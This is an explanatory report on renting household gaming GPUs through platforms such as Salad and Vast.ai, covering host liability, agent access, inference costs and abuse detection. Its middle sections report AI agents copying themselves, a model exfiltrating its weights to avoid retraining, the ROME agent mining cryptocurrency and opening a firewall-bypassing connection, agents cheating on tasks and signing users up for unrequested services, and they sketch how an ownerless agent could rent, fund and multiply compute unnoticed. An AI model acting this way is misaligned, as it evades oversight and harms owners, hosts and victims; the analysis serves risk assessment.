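Salad's own liability depends on its separate terms for hosts. Hosts should check those terms for a limit on how much Salad would pay and for any promise by the host to cover Salad's costs, both of which are common in contracts for online services. Even for a host with a good claim, suing might cost more than the loss, so the host would probably bear most small losses, such as a few days without an account or an hour of a lawyer's time.

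A host who receives a complaint should stop the app, save the notice and their earnings history, and ask Salad in writing to keep its records from that period. If the police are involved, the host should speak to a lawyer before explaining what happened. A separate internet line for the PC would protect the family's accounts from any blocks, but it would probably cost more than many hosts earn, and the host would still be the subscriber.

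### Services that don't expose the household's address

Services that accept only prompts, such as FAR AI, Darkbloom and Salad's AI Gateway, largely avoid this problem, because the model can answer without contacting websites from the host's home. If an AI agent or other software acts on the model's answers, it does so from wherever it is running, so it doesn't use the host's home internet address.

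The drawback is that buyers can't run their own software. A company that only wants to summarise documents may not mind, but a buyer like Civitai would.

Vast.ai lets buyers run any software, so its hosts should assume that jobs can use their internet connection unless the company confirms otherwise. Buyers' traffic is less risky when it comes from a professional data centre, where the address belongs to a business with staff to handle complaints.

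A platform can also keep containers and restrict where they connect. For example, Salad could let a job reach online model libraries, common storage services and the buyer's own server, and block everything else. Most inference jobs need little more than this. Buyers would have to list the addresses their jobs need in advance, and a job would fail if they forgot one. Permitted storage services could also hold harmful files, so the restriction would reduce abuse but not eliminate it.

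Alternatively, Salad could send all of a job's outgoing traffic through its own servers, so that websites would see one of Salad's addresses. Complaints would then go to Salad, which knows the buyer's account, instead of the host. Salad already runs servers that carry traffic between customers and households, so it has much of the experience it would need.

This would add a short delay and a data charge. At Civitai's rate of one image every five seconds, a card makes 720 images an hour. If each image is 1.5 megabytes, that is about 1.1 GB, which would cost Salad about 2 cents an hour at an assumed $0.02 per GB. This is around 9% of Salad's lowest hourly price for an RTX 5090, or 22% for an RTX 3090. Salad could reduce the cost by letting jobs download large model files directly from well-known libraries, which are unlikely to complain about such downloads from a household.

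Web scrapers would lose the most, because websites would block Salad's addresses more often. Salad could still sell them residential access as a separate option, limited to verified companies and to hosts who agree to it. Those buyers would pay more, and Salad could pay hosts for the use of their address as well as their graphics card. Other buyers would lose very little, since a program that makes pictures or transcribes recordings works equally well from a data centre's address.

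## Judging whether an AI agent could rent the cards

An AI agent can already rent gaming cards on Salad if a customer gives it access to a funded account, and Salad encourages this. It is harder to judge whether an agent could rent them without anyone being accountable for it, and whether it would choose these cards if it could.

Suppose a company tells a coding agent to rent 20 cards, transcribe a backlog of recordings and then stop the job. The company set the task, pays the bill and can answer a complaint, so it is as accountable as it would be without the agent.

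A scammer could give an agent the same access through an account in a false name. Or an honest customer could give an agent too much freedom and lose track of what it has started. Both agents have an owner, but investigators can't find the scammer, and the honest customer is no longer in control.

An agent could also have no owner. For example, another agent might have started it and given it some cryptocurrency. No person would have chosen its task, and a victim might have nobody to sue.

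Salad might see the same thing in all of these situations: a plausible name, an email address, a payment and then orders from software. A customer might also forget about an agent or die while it is running. Jobs on Salad stop soon after the prepaid credit runs out, and unused credit expires after 12 months, so a forgotten agent would normally run out of money. But Salad can refill the balance from a saved card whenever it falls below an amount the customer has chosen. An agent on that kind of account could keep renting until the card expired or somebody noticed the charges.

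### Agents that work for known customers

By November 2026, Salad had put instructions for AI agents at the top of the documentation pages for SaladCloud, its service for buyers. In them, Salad asks agents to look up current prices and availability instead of guessing, to check that every change has worked, and to stop if they aren't sure whether a purchase went through. Salad also offers a command-line program designed for agents as well as people, and "skills", which are packaged instructions that an agent can install with one command.

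Salad's instructions forbid agents from stopping jobs or reducing capacity unless the user clearly wants this. They have no matching rule about adding capacity, which is odd because an unwanted job costs the customer money for as long as it runs.

To place orders, an agent needs a key, a long password that software sends with each request. SaladCloud's *Using the API* warns that a key handed to an agent "grants everything your account can reach". If a customer belongs to three organisations on Salad, an agent with the customer's key can start jobs in all three. A customer who loses control of an agent can replace the key, and by default the old one stops working at once. This would prevent new orders, but the customer would presumably still have to stop any jobs already running.

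Runpod lets customers create keys with fewer permissions. McKeag, explaining the feature for Runpod, noted that someone with a leaked key could rent machines at the customer's expense, for example to mine Bitcoin. A limited key protects against an agent's mistakes in the same way. On Salad, an agent can't spend much more than the customer has prepaid, but automatic refills remove most of that protection.

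Agents can also use Salad's network to run the model that makes their decisions. A SaladCloud guide explains how to do this with Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research. The agent's own program runs on the customer's computer. The simplest way to reach a model is through the AI Gateway, which offers four. SaladCloud's *Getting Started with Salad AI Gateway* recommends two of them for "agentic tasks".

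Customers who run the model in their own container have to turn off its password protection, because Hermes can't send the key in the form Salad expects. Anyone who found the container's address could then use the model, and Salad's records would still point to the customer who rented the card.

Other platforms offer much the same. According to *Using Vast.ai with Agents*, an agent can do everything "from renting a GPU to a working result, hands-off". Vast.ai has a second skill for hosts, which lets an agent list a machine, set its price and check its earnings. A rental could therefore have an agent on each side, although each agent would need a key from an existing account. Runpod's *Agent skills for AI coding tools* describes similar tools, and one of its example requests is for an RTX 4090, a gaming card.

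So automated orders are normal for these companies, and they can't treat a customer as suspicious just for placing orders through software at 3 a.m.

### What still needs a person

On Salad, the customer has to open an account, create an organisation, pay and copy the key from the website. Software can do the rest. Salad's guide from August 2026 shows how to set up a job with one request and start it with another.

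But an agent may be able to complete these steps, even though Salad wrote its guides for people. The guides don't mention any test of whether a visitor is human, though the website may have one. Agents can operate web browsers, so a completed form is weak evidence that a person filled it in.

Some smaller companies let software register by itself. One is BuildOrDie, which sells small servers and runs agents for its customers. According to its *API Reference*, software can open an account without an email address by solving a puzzle that the company considers easy for an AI agent and hard for a human. A person can claim the account later.

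A new BuildOrDie account starts with no credit, however, and credit has to come from a verified account or through Stripe. (An example on the same page shows a new account with $5, which may reflect an earlier policy.) The servers have at most four processor cores and 8 GB of memory, and the price list doesn't include graphics cards. The servers would be poorly suited to running a capable model, but customers can also pay to prompt models that run elsewhere.

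Salad asks for more details at registration than BuildOrDie does, but it accepts payment from a cryptocurrency wallet. BuildOrDie is stricter about who pays, which probably makes its approach better for finding a responsible person, because a name is much easier to invent than a bank account.

An anonymous web page, *Build AI Agents in 5 Minutes*, advertises an even more open service. Software can request a key without registering, receives some free credit and can buy more in USDC. The page is a weak source, and the services it lists include running code and storing files but not renting graphics cards. Still, it shows that somebody sees a market in selling directly to agents. If Salad or Vast.ai started selling this way, their hosts would have good reason to ask who is responsible for an account that no person opened.

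### Tests of whether agents can get compute

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of "rogue replication" in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the analysis treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. METR's analysis described what might happen, and other researchers then measured how well models could carry out the individual steps.

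The UK government's AI Security Institute published a test called RepliBench in 2025. The test's 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining resources, copying a model's files, installing the model on new machines and keeping access to them. In some tasks, the agent has to buy computing power from a cloud company or pass a know-your-customer check for a financial service.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups. A task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. That standard is generous for many purposes, but less so for sign-up, because a person or agent can often reapply after a first application fails.

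In its later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute compared models over time on 11 of the groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. Models were best at simplified versions of obtaining compute and money, and had more trouble installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access.

At the time, the institute thought agents were unlikely to manage all of this in the real world, where they would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. Even an agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

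In 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told AI agents to break into a deliberately insecure server, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models improved from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which GPT-5.4 did more than half the time.

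Claude and GPT models couldn't copy themselves because their files stay with their developers, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese open-weight model. Smaller Qwen models did copy themselves, and Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on one machine, and in 2 hours and 41 minutes it had spread to three more machines, on three continents.

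Salad's AI Gateway lets customers pay to prompt the same Qwen3.6-27B. They receive only the model's answers, so the Gateway isn't a means of escape. But anyone can download the model from elsewhere, and Air and colleagues consider it small enough to fit on the best gaming cards.

The test was easier than a real attack. Each server had one simple flaw and no active defences, and the researchers told the agent which server to attack. They set up all the machines themselves, with data-centre cards, so the test involved no household PCs. The researchers think the main obstacle to a real attack would probably be finding vulnerable servers with suitable graphics cards.

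None of this measures whether an agent could rent a card from a stranger and keep paying for it. RepliBench comes closest because it includes buying computing power, but only in a simplified setting. Air and colleagues tested model copying more realistically, but their agent stole computing power instead of renting it.

A capable agent may also never try to do any of this. In its tests up to late 2025, the institute saw no model try to copy itself spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite experiments with less reassuring results. In one, more than half of the models tried to replicate when researchers gave them access to a group of servers and put them under pressure, for example with a heavy workload. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own files in 35% to 80% of trials,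 compared with 0.5% without that training. Both teams created situations that would encourage copying, so their results show that models can do this but not how often they would in ordinary use.

### What agents have done outside such tests

The clearest public case of an agent taking computing power without permission comes from a research team linked to Alibaba. While the team was training an agent called ROME, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal systems. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the alerts kept returning, the researchers compared their times with the agent's activity and found that the alerts occurred when the agent was running programs.

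The agent had used some of the team's graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall. It hadn't been instructed to do either, according to *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper about the project. The paper doesn't report how much the agent mined or whether it ever controlled any coins, so the case doesn't show an agent earning money and spending it on more computing power.

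In May 2026, an AI agent with a known owner rented five large machines from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run. The owner had asked for the scan. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours for work that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done, according to Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*. The bill went to the owner, who was responsible for the agent. AWS reduced it to $1,894, and the owner asked the community for donations.

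Smith (2026), in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*, describes a similar case. Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer, and it also signed him up for cloud services he hadn't requested. This is a single anecdote, but it is directly relevant to sign-up. Amazon's records would have shown Posta as the customer.

| Case | Whose computing power or money | Household cards? | Who was accountable |
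|---|---|---|---|
| ROME mines cryptocurrency during training | The research team's cloud servers | No | The research team |
| An agent overspends on the DN42 scan | The owner's AWS account | No | The owner |
| An agent adds cloud services nobody requested | The user's AWS account | No | The user |
| Agents copy models in Palisade's test | The researchers' data-centre cards | No | The researchers |

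There is no known public report of an agent renting household cards without authorisation. This is only limited reassurance, because such a rental could go unnoticed. The ROME case was discovered through a firewall alert, and the DN42 case through an unexpectedly large bill to the owner. If an agent paid Salad in advance from its own wallet, nobody would get an unexpected bill, the host couldn't see the job, and Salad would delete the job's files when it ended. Salad would be best placed to notice, but it doesn't publish how many accounts it closes or why.

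### Why these platforms could be a supplier

An agent with some money but no legal identity would need a seller that didn't check who it was. Salad may be one. Its published process lets a buyer pay in cryptocurrency, and its guides mention no identity document. The customer can then manage everything with software. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) argues more broadly that cryptocurrency gives agents a way into the economy, because they can use it to exchange funds and set up businesses.

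Agents are also getting more access to ordinary money. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect agents to financial services. It found that newer tools increasingly let agents carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, while earlier ones mostly let them read data.

Renting would also remove the main obstacle that Air and colleagues identified. An agent stealing computing power has to find a poorly protected server with a good graphics card, whereas a rental platform supplies cards to anyone who pays. In earlier research by Pan and colleagues, which Air and colleagues cite, an agent running on an open-weight model copied itself in 70% of attempts when the researchers gave it direct access to the target machine. A paying customer likewise gets legitimate access to run software on a machine, though Salad's containers are more restricted than a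 full server.

An agent would also attract less attention on a rental platform. On Salad, most paying customers' jobs involve large downloads and run graphics cards at full power. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) argues that secretly spreading a current large model would be easy to detect because of its size and the computing power it needs. That argument is strong for an office network, where a sudden download of many gigabytes would look strange, but weaker for Salad and for models small enough to run on a gaming card.

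An agent would need only $5 to begin renting on Salad. That is the minimum payment, and it buys 20 hours on an RTX 5090 at the lowest published price.

### Why an agent might go elsewhere

Data-centre cards would suit an agent better than gaming cards. The ones in Palisade's test have 80 GB of memory, against 32 GB on the best gaming card, and they don't go offline when a host wants to play a game. Air and colleagues put the rent for an A100, the older of the two cards they used, at $1 to $2 an hour. For $1 an hour, an agent could rent four RTX 5090s on Salad, but it might reasonably prefer one card that can hold a larger model and stay online. Companies such as Runpod rent out data-centre cards and offer the same kind of tools for agents. Salad's support for agents is therefore no special reason to choose it, although its low prices and acceptance of cryptocurrency might be.

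Stolen accounts offer much more. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who take over companies' access to AI models and cloud services, and underground markets for the stolen logins. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases. At $0.25 an hour per card, $100,000 would rent about 16,700 RTX 5090s for a day, slightly more than the total number of cards Salad says are active daily. A stolen account may also give access to models far stronger than any that fit on a gaming card.

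The thieves in Google's investigation were human, so this is evidence of what works for criminals, not of what agents do. One serious weakness of stolen access is that the owner eventually sees the bill. An agent that paid for its own cards could keep using them longer because nobody else would be billed. Theft is therefore better for getting a lot of computing power quickly, while renting might suit an agent that needs a little for months.

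An agent inside an AI company might not need an outside supplier, since its developer's cards are closer and more powerful. METR investigated this possibility in 2026 and found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. 80,000 Hours suggests that training rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem by any available means. An agent trained this way might seek more computing power just to finish its task, without any wish to survive or escape. ROME also used cards it already had access to.

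A human who believes in an agent's cause, or whom it pays, could make all of this easier by opening an account and handing over the key. An agent would therefore probably not sign up alone, but that doesn't make it less likely to use Salad, because the helper could open an account there as easily as anywhere else. The helper would be the buyer on record, but if the platform hadn't checked their identity, they could disappear and leave the agent running.

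Paying for the cards would also be a problem. ROME mined cryptocurrency on cards somebody else paid for, but mining on rented cards would probably lose money. Salad uses mining as a fallback when it has no better-paying container jobs, so a buyer's rent is likely to be higher than what the card could earn by mining. To keep renting, an agent would need another source of income, such as selling a service, committing fraud or asking for donations.

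Finally, Salad can cut off any agent it notices, because it controls the buyer's account, the credit and the stored copy of the container. An agent that planned ahead might avoid depending on one company by spreading its jobs across several platforms or choosing a token-based network. But being cut off is a serious risk only if somebody is likely to notice the agent.

On current evidence, an ownerless agent is unlikely to rent household cards. It would need money, a capable model small enough for the hardware, and a reason to prefer unreliable machines over the alternatives. A person running an agent under a false name is a much more likely customer, because they already have money, can handle any step the agent fails at, and would look for weak identity checks. Hosts therefore have a reason to want better checks on buyers even if they don't believe in runaway AI.

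### Evidence that would change this judgement

The most useful test would be a controlled one in which researchers, with a platform's permission, gave an agent a small budget and saw whether it could open an account, rent cards and keep a job running for a month without human help. Success would support the view that these platforms are a plausible supplier. Failure mainly because machines kept going offline would suggest that agents would prefer data centres.

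Platforms could learn a lot from their own records. Salad, for example, could count the accounts it closed for abuse and report how many had paid in cryptocurrency and how many had an owner it could reach. An email reply wouldn't be enough, since an agent can write one. The concern would be much more serious if many accounts had no reachable owner. If almost every account belonged to a real person or company, hosts could worry less, even though the sign-up process looks weak.

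Future incidents will also be informative if investigators report where the agent got its computing power. In the cases documented so far, it appears to have come from developers' own servers and ordinary cloud accounts. More cases like these would suggest that agents use whatever computing power is easiest to get. One confirmed case of an ownerless agent paying to rent household cards would show that this can happen, but several would be needed to show that agents prefer them.

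Changes in the models could matter more than changes at the platforms. If open-weight models that fit on a gaming card become good at the later steps tested in RepliBench, such as keeping access to machines, household cards will become more useful to an unaccountable agent even if Salad changes nothing. Researchers can measure this in advance by repeating the tests on small models. Stricter identity checks at Salad would make the cards harder for such an agent to rent.

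## Calculating how much AI the rented cards could run

One rented gaming card can run a model that works as a fairly capable agent. Renting an RTX 5090 costs about $6 a day at Salad's published starting price. Household cards are much less useful for the largest open-weight models, which would have to be split across cards in many homes.

### How much memory a model needs

A model's parameters are the numbers that make it up, and the memory they take is their count multiplied by the bytes each one uses. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, 32 billion parameters take 16 GB. They fit on a 24 GB card such as an RTX 3090 or 4090 and leave almost 8 GB free, since Windows reserves a little of the card's memory.

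The model needs that free space for the text it is processing. In a common design with 64 layers (successive stages of calculation), each layer stores 2,048 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, that is about 0.26 MB per token, so 8 GB holds roughly 30,000 tokens, though many newer models store less per token. A coding agent can use up 30,000 tokens by opening a few long files.

A trillion parameters at 4 bits each take up 500 GB. Twenty-one cards with 24 GB each could hold them, but only 4 GB in total would be left for working memory, so a usable system would need more cards.

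Stronger compression can let a card run larger models. Bartlett (2026), in *A 74B model at 128K, on one used 3090*, ran a 74-billion-parameter Nvidia model on a 24 GB card, with room for 128,000 tokens of text. At half a byte per parameter, the model alone would have taken 37 GB. But compression can make a model worse. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, tested a 27-billion-parameter model that its developer had compressed to 7.2 GB. It ran 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary 4-bit version but got only 12 of 47 routing questions right, while the 4-bit version got 19.

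A PC can also keep part of a model in its main memory. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes Axel Labs running a model with 748 billion parameters on a PC with one RTX 4090. Even at 4 bits per parameter, that model takes 374 GB, but most gaming PCs have 16 to 64 GB of main memory. A few machines on Vast.ai, such as the one with 451 GB, come closer.

Speed depends on how much of the model the card has to read for each token. An RTX 3090 reads up to 936 GB a second from its memory. A 27-billion-parameter model takes 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. If the card has to read all of that for each token, it can write at most 69 tokens a second for one user. An RTX 5090 reads 1,792 GB a second, which raises the limit to 133.

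"Mixture of experts" models get around this by using only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the models on Salad's AI Gateway, needs memory for 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it runs much faster than a model of the same size that uses all of them.

### Why splitting a model across homes is slow

A platform can run a model that is too large for one card by splitting its layers among several PCs. Each PC in turn runs its layers and passes the result to the next, until the last PC produces a token. The first PC can't start on the next token until it receives that one.

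With 21 PCs and 30 milliseconds for each transfer, including the one from the last PC back to the first, the network adds 0.63 seconds to every token. A 1,000-token answer would take ten and a half minutes, even if the cards calculated instantly.

Measured results are in the same range. In 2022, Borzunov and colleagues reported that Petals, a system that splits a model across computers connected over the internet, ran a 176-billion-parameter model on consumer cards at about one token a second.

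Faster home connections wouldn't help much with writing, because each transfer is small. A model that passes 8,192 two-byte numbers per token from one PC to the next sends about 16 kilobytes, which takes 7 ms at 20 megabits per second. But reading a 10,000-token document would require each PC to send 164 MB to the next, which takes more than a minute at that speed. Agents read far more than they write, so this would slow them down badly.

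Cards in a data centre avoid most of this delay because they sit side by side and exchange data over very fast links, such as Nvidia's NVLink. Salad tells buyers that its household network isn't suited to training across several cards with NVLink.

A chain of PCs can produce more text in total by serving several users at once. While the second PC works on one user's token, the first can start on another's, though each user waits as long as before. Some models can also predict several tokens ahead, which would shorten the wait. If an average of three predictions were correct on each trip around the chain, each trip would produce four tokens instead of one, and the delay would fall to about 0.16 seconds per token.

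Anyone who only wants answers from a large open model would still pay far less by buying them from a company with a data centre. At $0.18 an hour, Salad's older starting price for an RTX 4090, 21 cards cost $3.78 an hour. One user would get at most 5,714 tokens in that time, at a cost of about $660 per million tokens. If 21 users shared the chain, the cost would fall to about $31 per million. Doubleword's *Open-weight models, wholesale prices* lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the 748-billion-parameter model, at $0.48 per million output tokens.

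### FAR AI's claim of 100 milliseconds

FAR Labs plans to split models across hosts' machines and claims a latency of 100 ms or less, according to Tom's Hardware. FAR AI's *Distributed compute for real-time inference* promises fast responses but gives no latency figure or test method, so it isn't clear what the company measured.

If the promised 100 ms is the wait for the first token, the claim is plausible for a short prompt and a small model on one nearby PC. If it is the time for each token, transfers between three homes would take 90 ms, leaving 10 ms for calculation, and a chain of 21 homes would take more than six times as long as promised. It is unlikely to mean the time for a complete answer of any length, because a 200-token reply in 100 ms would require 2,000 tokens a second.

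FAR Labs most likely means the time to the first token, or the travel time to the nearest machine. It is aiming at smaller open models, many of which don't need to be split across machines. To make the claim testable, it would have to publish which model it used, the prompt length, the number of machines and the distance between them.

### What a model on one card can do

Qwen3.8-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is among the strongest models that fit on a 24 GB card in late 2026. Alibaba's Qwen team also released Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters and would fill 50 of these cards at 4 bits per parameter. The table compares the two models on three tests of agents. The scores are the Qwen team's own, taken from Qwen and from LM Studio, which makes software for running models at home. In Terminal-Bench, an agent has to complete tasks by typing commands, and in the other two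 tests it has to change software.

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.4 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 86.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.5 | 61.7 | 60.6 | 67.7 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 13.3 | 42.2 | 21.6 | 56.6 |

The small model performs about as well as the previous generation's large one, and much better on DeepSWE. It still trails the current large model by 6 to 14 points and fails twice as often on Terminal-Bench, which matters for an agent that has to complete many tasks in a row without help.

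Qwen3.8-27B also scored 84.3 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer, up from 63.9 for Qwen3.6-27B. Salad's AI Gateway offers Qwen3.6-27B but not Qwen3.8-27B, so a buyer who wants the newer model from Salad has to rent a card and run the model in a container.

The model would probably score lower than this on a rented card. On the two software tests, the Qwen team let it work with up to 256,000 tokens of text, which may not fit in a 24 GB card's memory alongside the model. Compressing the model to 4 bits may also reduce its quality somewhat.

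Test scores can also overstate how well small models do real work. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in an earlier analysis that the best models that could run on a single gaming card matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months before. It warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

Inkling 2 Mini, a 26-billion-parameter model, beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks. But Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that Inkling ranked lower than Qwen in the first independent test of real coding work, where it read the code but did not edit any files.

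A model on one card can therefore probably handle routine work such as writing short programs, filling in web forms and answering messages. It is less likely to manage a business for weeks without a serious mistake. A buyer can rent more cards to run more agents, but copies of the same model tend to make the same kinds of mistake, so adding copies is a poor substitute for using a better model.

### Keeping an agent running when PCs go offline

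Household PCs can leave the network without warning. Salad's *Service Performance and Reliability Overview* describes a 2025 test that ran 100 replicas for a week at the company's highest priority. Salad had to move a replica to another PC 182 times, about once for every 92 hours of each replica's scheduled running time. Interrupted runs had lasted 35 hours on average, and 25 replicas ran all week without a break. Moves fell from more than 45 a day to fewer than 15 over the week.

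At the average rate, 20 replicas would be interrupted about 156 times over 30 days, and at the lower rate fewer than 90 times. A model split across 21 homes would be far more fragile, because the whole chain would stop whenever any one PC did, which at the average rate would happen every four or five hours.

Replacements also take time to start. In the same test, which used a 5.5 GB container, half of the replicas were running within 10 minutes and 90% within 40. A container that included a 13.5 GB model would usually take longer. The buyer could leave the model out and download it after the container starts, but Salad charges from the moment the container runs. The buyer would then pay for 18 minutes of downloading per start at 100 megabits per second, or an hour and a half at 20 megabits per second.

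Salad advises buyers to run at least two replicas so that one can keep working while the other is replaced. On average, more than 99% of the requested replicas were running during the test. If each replica were down 1% of the time, independently of the other, both would be down at the same time for about four minutes in 720 hours.

That estimate is too optimistic for a buyer who pays the lowest prices. According to Salad's *Priority Pricing*, higher-priority jobs can displace lower-priority ones, so a rush of better-paying customers could displace both replicas at once. A buyer paying the starting prices on Salad's website therefore can't count on the reliability in Salad's test.

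Losing the model is a small problem for an agent because the next PC loads the same files, but losing its notes would be worse. A replacement PC starts with an empty disk, so the agent has to use an outside storage company to keep its plans, passwords and a record of what it has done. Salad offers Kelpie, an open-source tool that saves and restores this kind of progress, and customers have used it for hundreds of thousands of hours of scientific simulations and model training.

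Slow home uploads hardly matter, because an agent's notes are mostly text. A record of 100,000 tokens is about 400 kilobytes, which uploads in a fraction of a second even at 20 megabits per second. If an agent saved its notes every ten minutes, it would lose about five minutes of work per interruption, or 13 hours over 156 interruptions. That is about 0.1% of the 14,400 hours that 20 replicas run in a month. According to Salad's *Long-Running Tasks Solution Overview*, a single-replica job loses less than 4% of its time over a few days while waiting for a new PC.

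An interruption in the middle of an action is harder to handle. If a PC goes offline after an agent sends a payment but before the agent records it, the replacement may pay again or wrongly assume that the payment went through. Running two copies of the agent's own program could cause similar trouble, since both might do the same task. It therefore makes more sense to run one copy of the program somewhere stable and use the gaming cards only for the model.

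### What ten agents would cost

Running ten agents for 30 days with two replicas of each agent's model takes 14,400 card-hours (10 agents × 2 replicas × 720 hours). Each extra 10 cents per card-hour adds $1,440 to the bill.

Salad's November 2026 billing guide gives an example price for only one gaming card, an RTX 5060 at $0.082 an hour. Its 8 GB of memory is too little for a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The table uses the older starting prices for larger cards, so current bills may be higher.

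It also includes the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card with 96 GB of memory, which Hugging Face's *Model Catalog* lists at $2.75 an hour with Qwen3.6-27B installed. For the options that charge by the token, each agent takes one step a minute, reading 20,000 tokens and writing 500. Over the month, the ten agents read 8.64 billion tokens and write 216 million. Salad's token prices come from its *AI Gateway Pricing*.

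| Option | Price | Ten agents for 30 days | Per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 RTX 3090s on Salad | $0.10 an hour each | $1,440 | $4.80 |
| 20 RTX 4090s on Salad | $0.18 an hour each | $2,592 | $8.64 |
| 20 RTX 5090s on Salad | $0.25 an hour each | $3,600 | $12.00 |
| 2 RTX 5090s on Salad, shared by all ten | $0.25 an hour each | $360 | $1.20 |
| 1 RTX PRO 6000 at Hugging Face, shared | $2.75 an hour | $1,980 | $6.60 |
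| Qwen3.6-27B from Salad, by the token | $0.29 in, $1.90 out per million | $2,916 | $9.72 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from Salad, by the token | $0.06 in, $0.95 out per million | $724 | $2.41 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from Doubleword, by the token | $0.12 in, $0.48 out per million | $1,140 | $3.80 |

Sharing cards makes the biggest difference, because a card can use the parameters it reads from memory for several agents' tokens at the same time. Five agents each writing 500 tokens a minute need 42 tokens a second in total, well below the 133 that an RTX 5090 could generate for a single user. Working memory is a tighter limit. In the 64-layer design described earlier, five agents with 20,000 tokens each would need 26 GB, more than the card has free, though a model that stores less per token might fit. If two cards proved too few, four would cost only $720.

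Twenty gaming cards are therefore a wasteful way to run ten agents. A single data-centre A100 would cost $720 to $1,440 for the month at the $1 to $2 an hour that Air and colleagues reported. Two shared gaming cards on Salad would cost even less. Renting the same two cards from Runpod, a conventional provider, would cost about $1,714 for the month, since it lists an RTX 5090 at $1.19 an hour.

Buying by the token is often cheaper for an agent that isn't always busy, because the customer pays nothing while the agent waits. At the prices in the table, renting two RTX 5090s for a single agent costs less than buying Qwen3.6-27B by the token only if the agent takes more than about 74 steps an hour. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is nearly 28 times as large as Qwen3.6-27B but costs less than half as much for the same work. However, Doubleword's price is for its "async" service, which may be too slow for an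 agent that needs each answer before it can take the next step. Parasail charges even less for some small models, such as Google's Gemma 4 31B at $0.07 in and $0.20 out, but only for work submitted in batches.

An agent that buys tokens still needs somewhere to run its own program. On Salad, a container with one processor core, 2 GB of memory and no graphics card costs $0.007 an hour, or about $5 a month. Any job that needs a graphics card can displace the container, so the agent's program could be interrupted there too.

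### What an agent would have to earn

An agent would need to clear $12 a day, or 50 cents an hour, to keep renting two RTX 5090s for its sole use. It would need only $1 to $3 a day if it shared cards or paid for a cheap model by the token. These sums are small compared with what a person earns, and a model that can write working programs could in principle earn them by selling simple services online.

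Finding customers and collecting the money would be harder. The agent would compete with companies that sell the same work done by better models, and many payment services require a legal name. It would also have to pay for storage, transaction fees and its own mistakes. An agent that clears $12 a day would need almost 18 months to pay for an error like the $6,531 scan of the DN42 network. None of the documented incidents shows an agent covering its computing costs for even a month.

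If an agent earned more than it cost, it could pay for copies of itself. An agent that costs $12 a day to run and earns $24 could support a second, and if the second earned as much, the two could support four in total. Growth would depend on whether the copies found new customers or competed for the same ones. The supply of cards would become a limit only much later. Salad allows up to 500 replicas in a group. If each replica ran on an RTX 5090 that served five agents, one full group would run 2,500 agents for $90,000 a month, provided that 500 of those cards were free.

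The agents would not need this income if a person funded them. Someone using a false name could run ten agents on two shared cards for $360 a month.

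## Judging whether a harmful job would be noticed and stopped

Salad can stop a harmful job on every PC at once, but it may not learn about the job until after the job has finished. The victim would probably notice first, and would have no obvious way to know that Salad was involved.

Suppose someone opens an account under a plausible company name, pays $100 in advance and rents 20 RTX 4090s at $0.18 an hour each. The total is $3.60 an hour, so the credit lasts almost 28 hours. They use the cards, each in a PC in a different home, to run an AI agent that tries stolen passwords on an online shop's login page. The shop decides to complain.

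### Who could notice

| Who | What they could see | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | Failed logins from 20 home internet addresses | The connection between the addresses, unless the attempts look alike |
| Each host | A busy graphics card, and later some pay for a container job | The buyer, the program and the websites it contacts |
| The internet provider | Encrypted connections from a customer's home to a shop | The passwords, and the fact that a stranger's program is sending them |
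| The payment company | A $100 payment to Salad | Everything the buyer does with the credit |
| Salad | One buyer running the same container on 20 PCs | What the job sends to the shop, unless Salad inspects its traffic |

The shop knows that something harmful is happening but doesn't know who is paying for it. Salad does, but neither can do much about the buyer until a complaint links the buyer to the harm.

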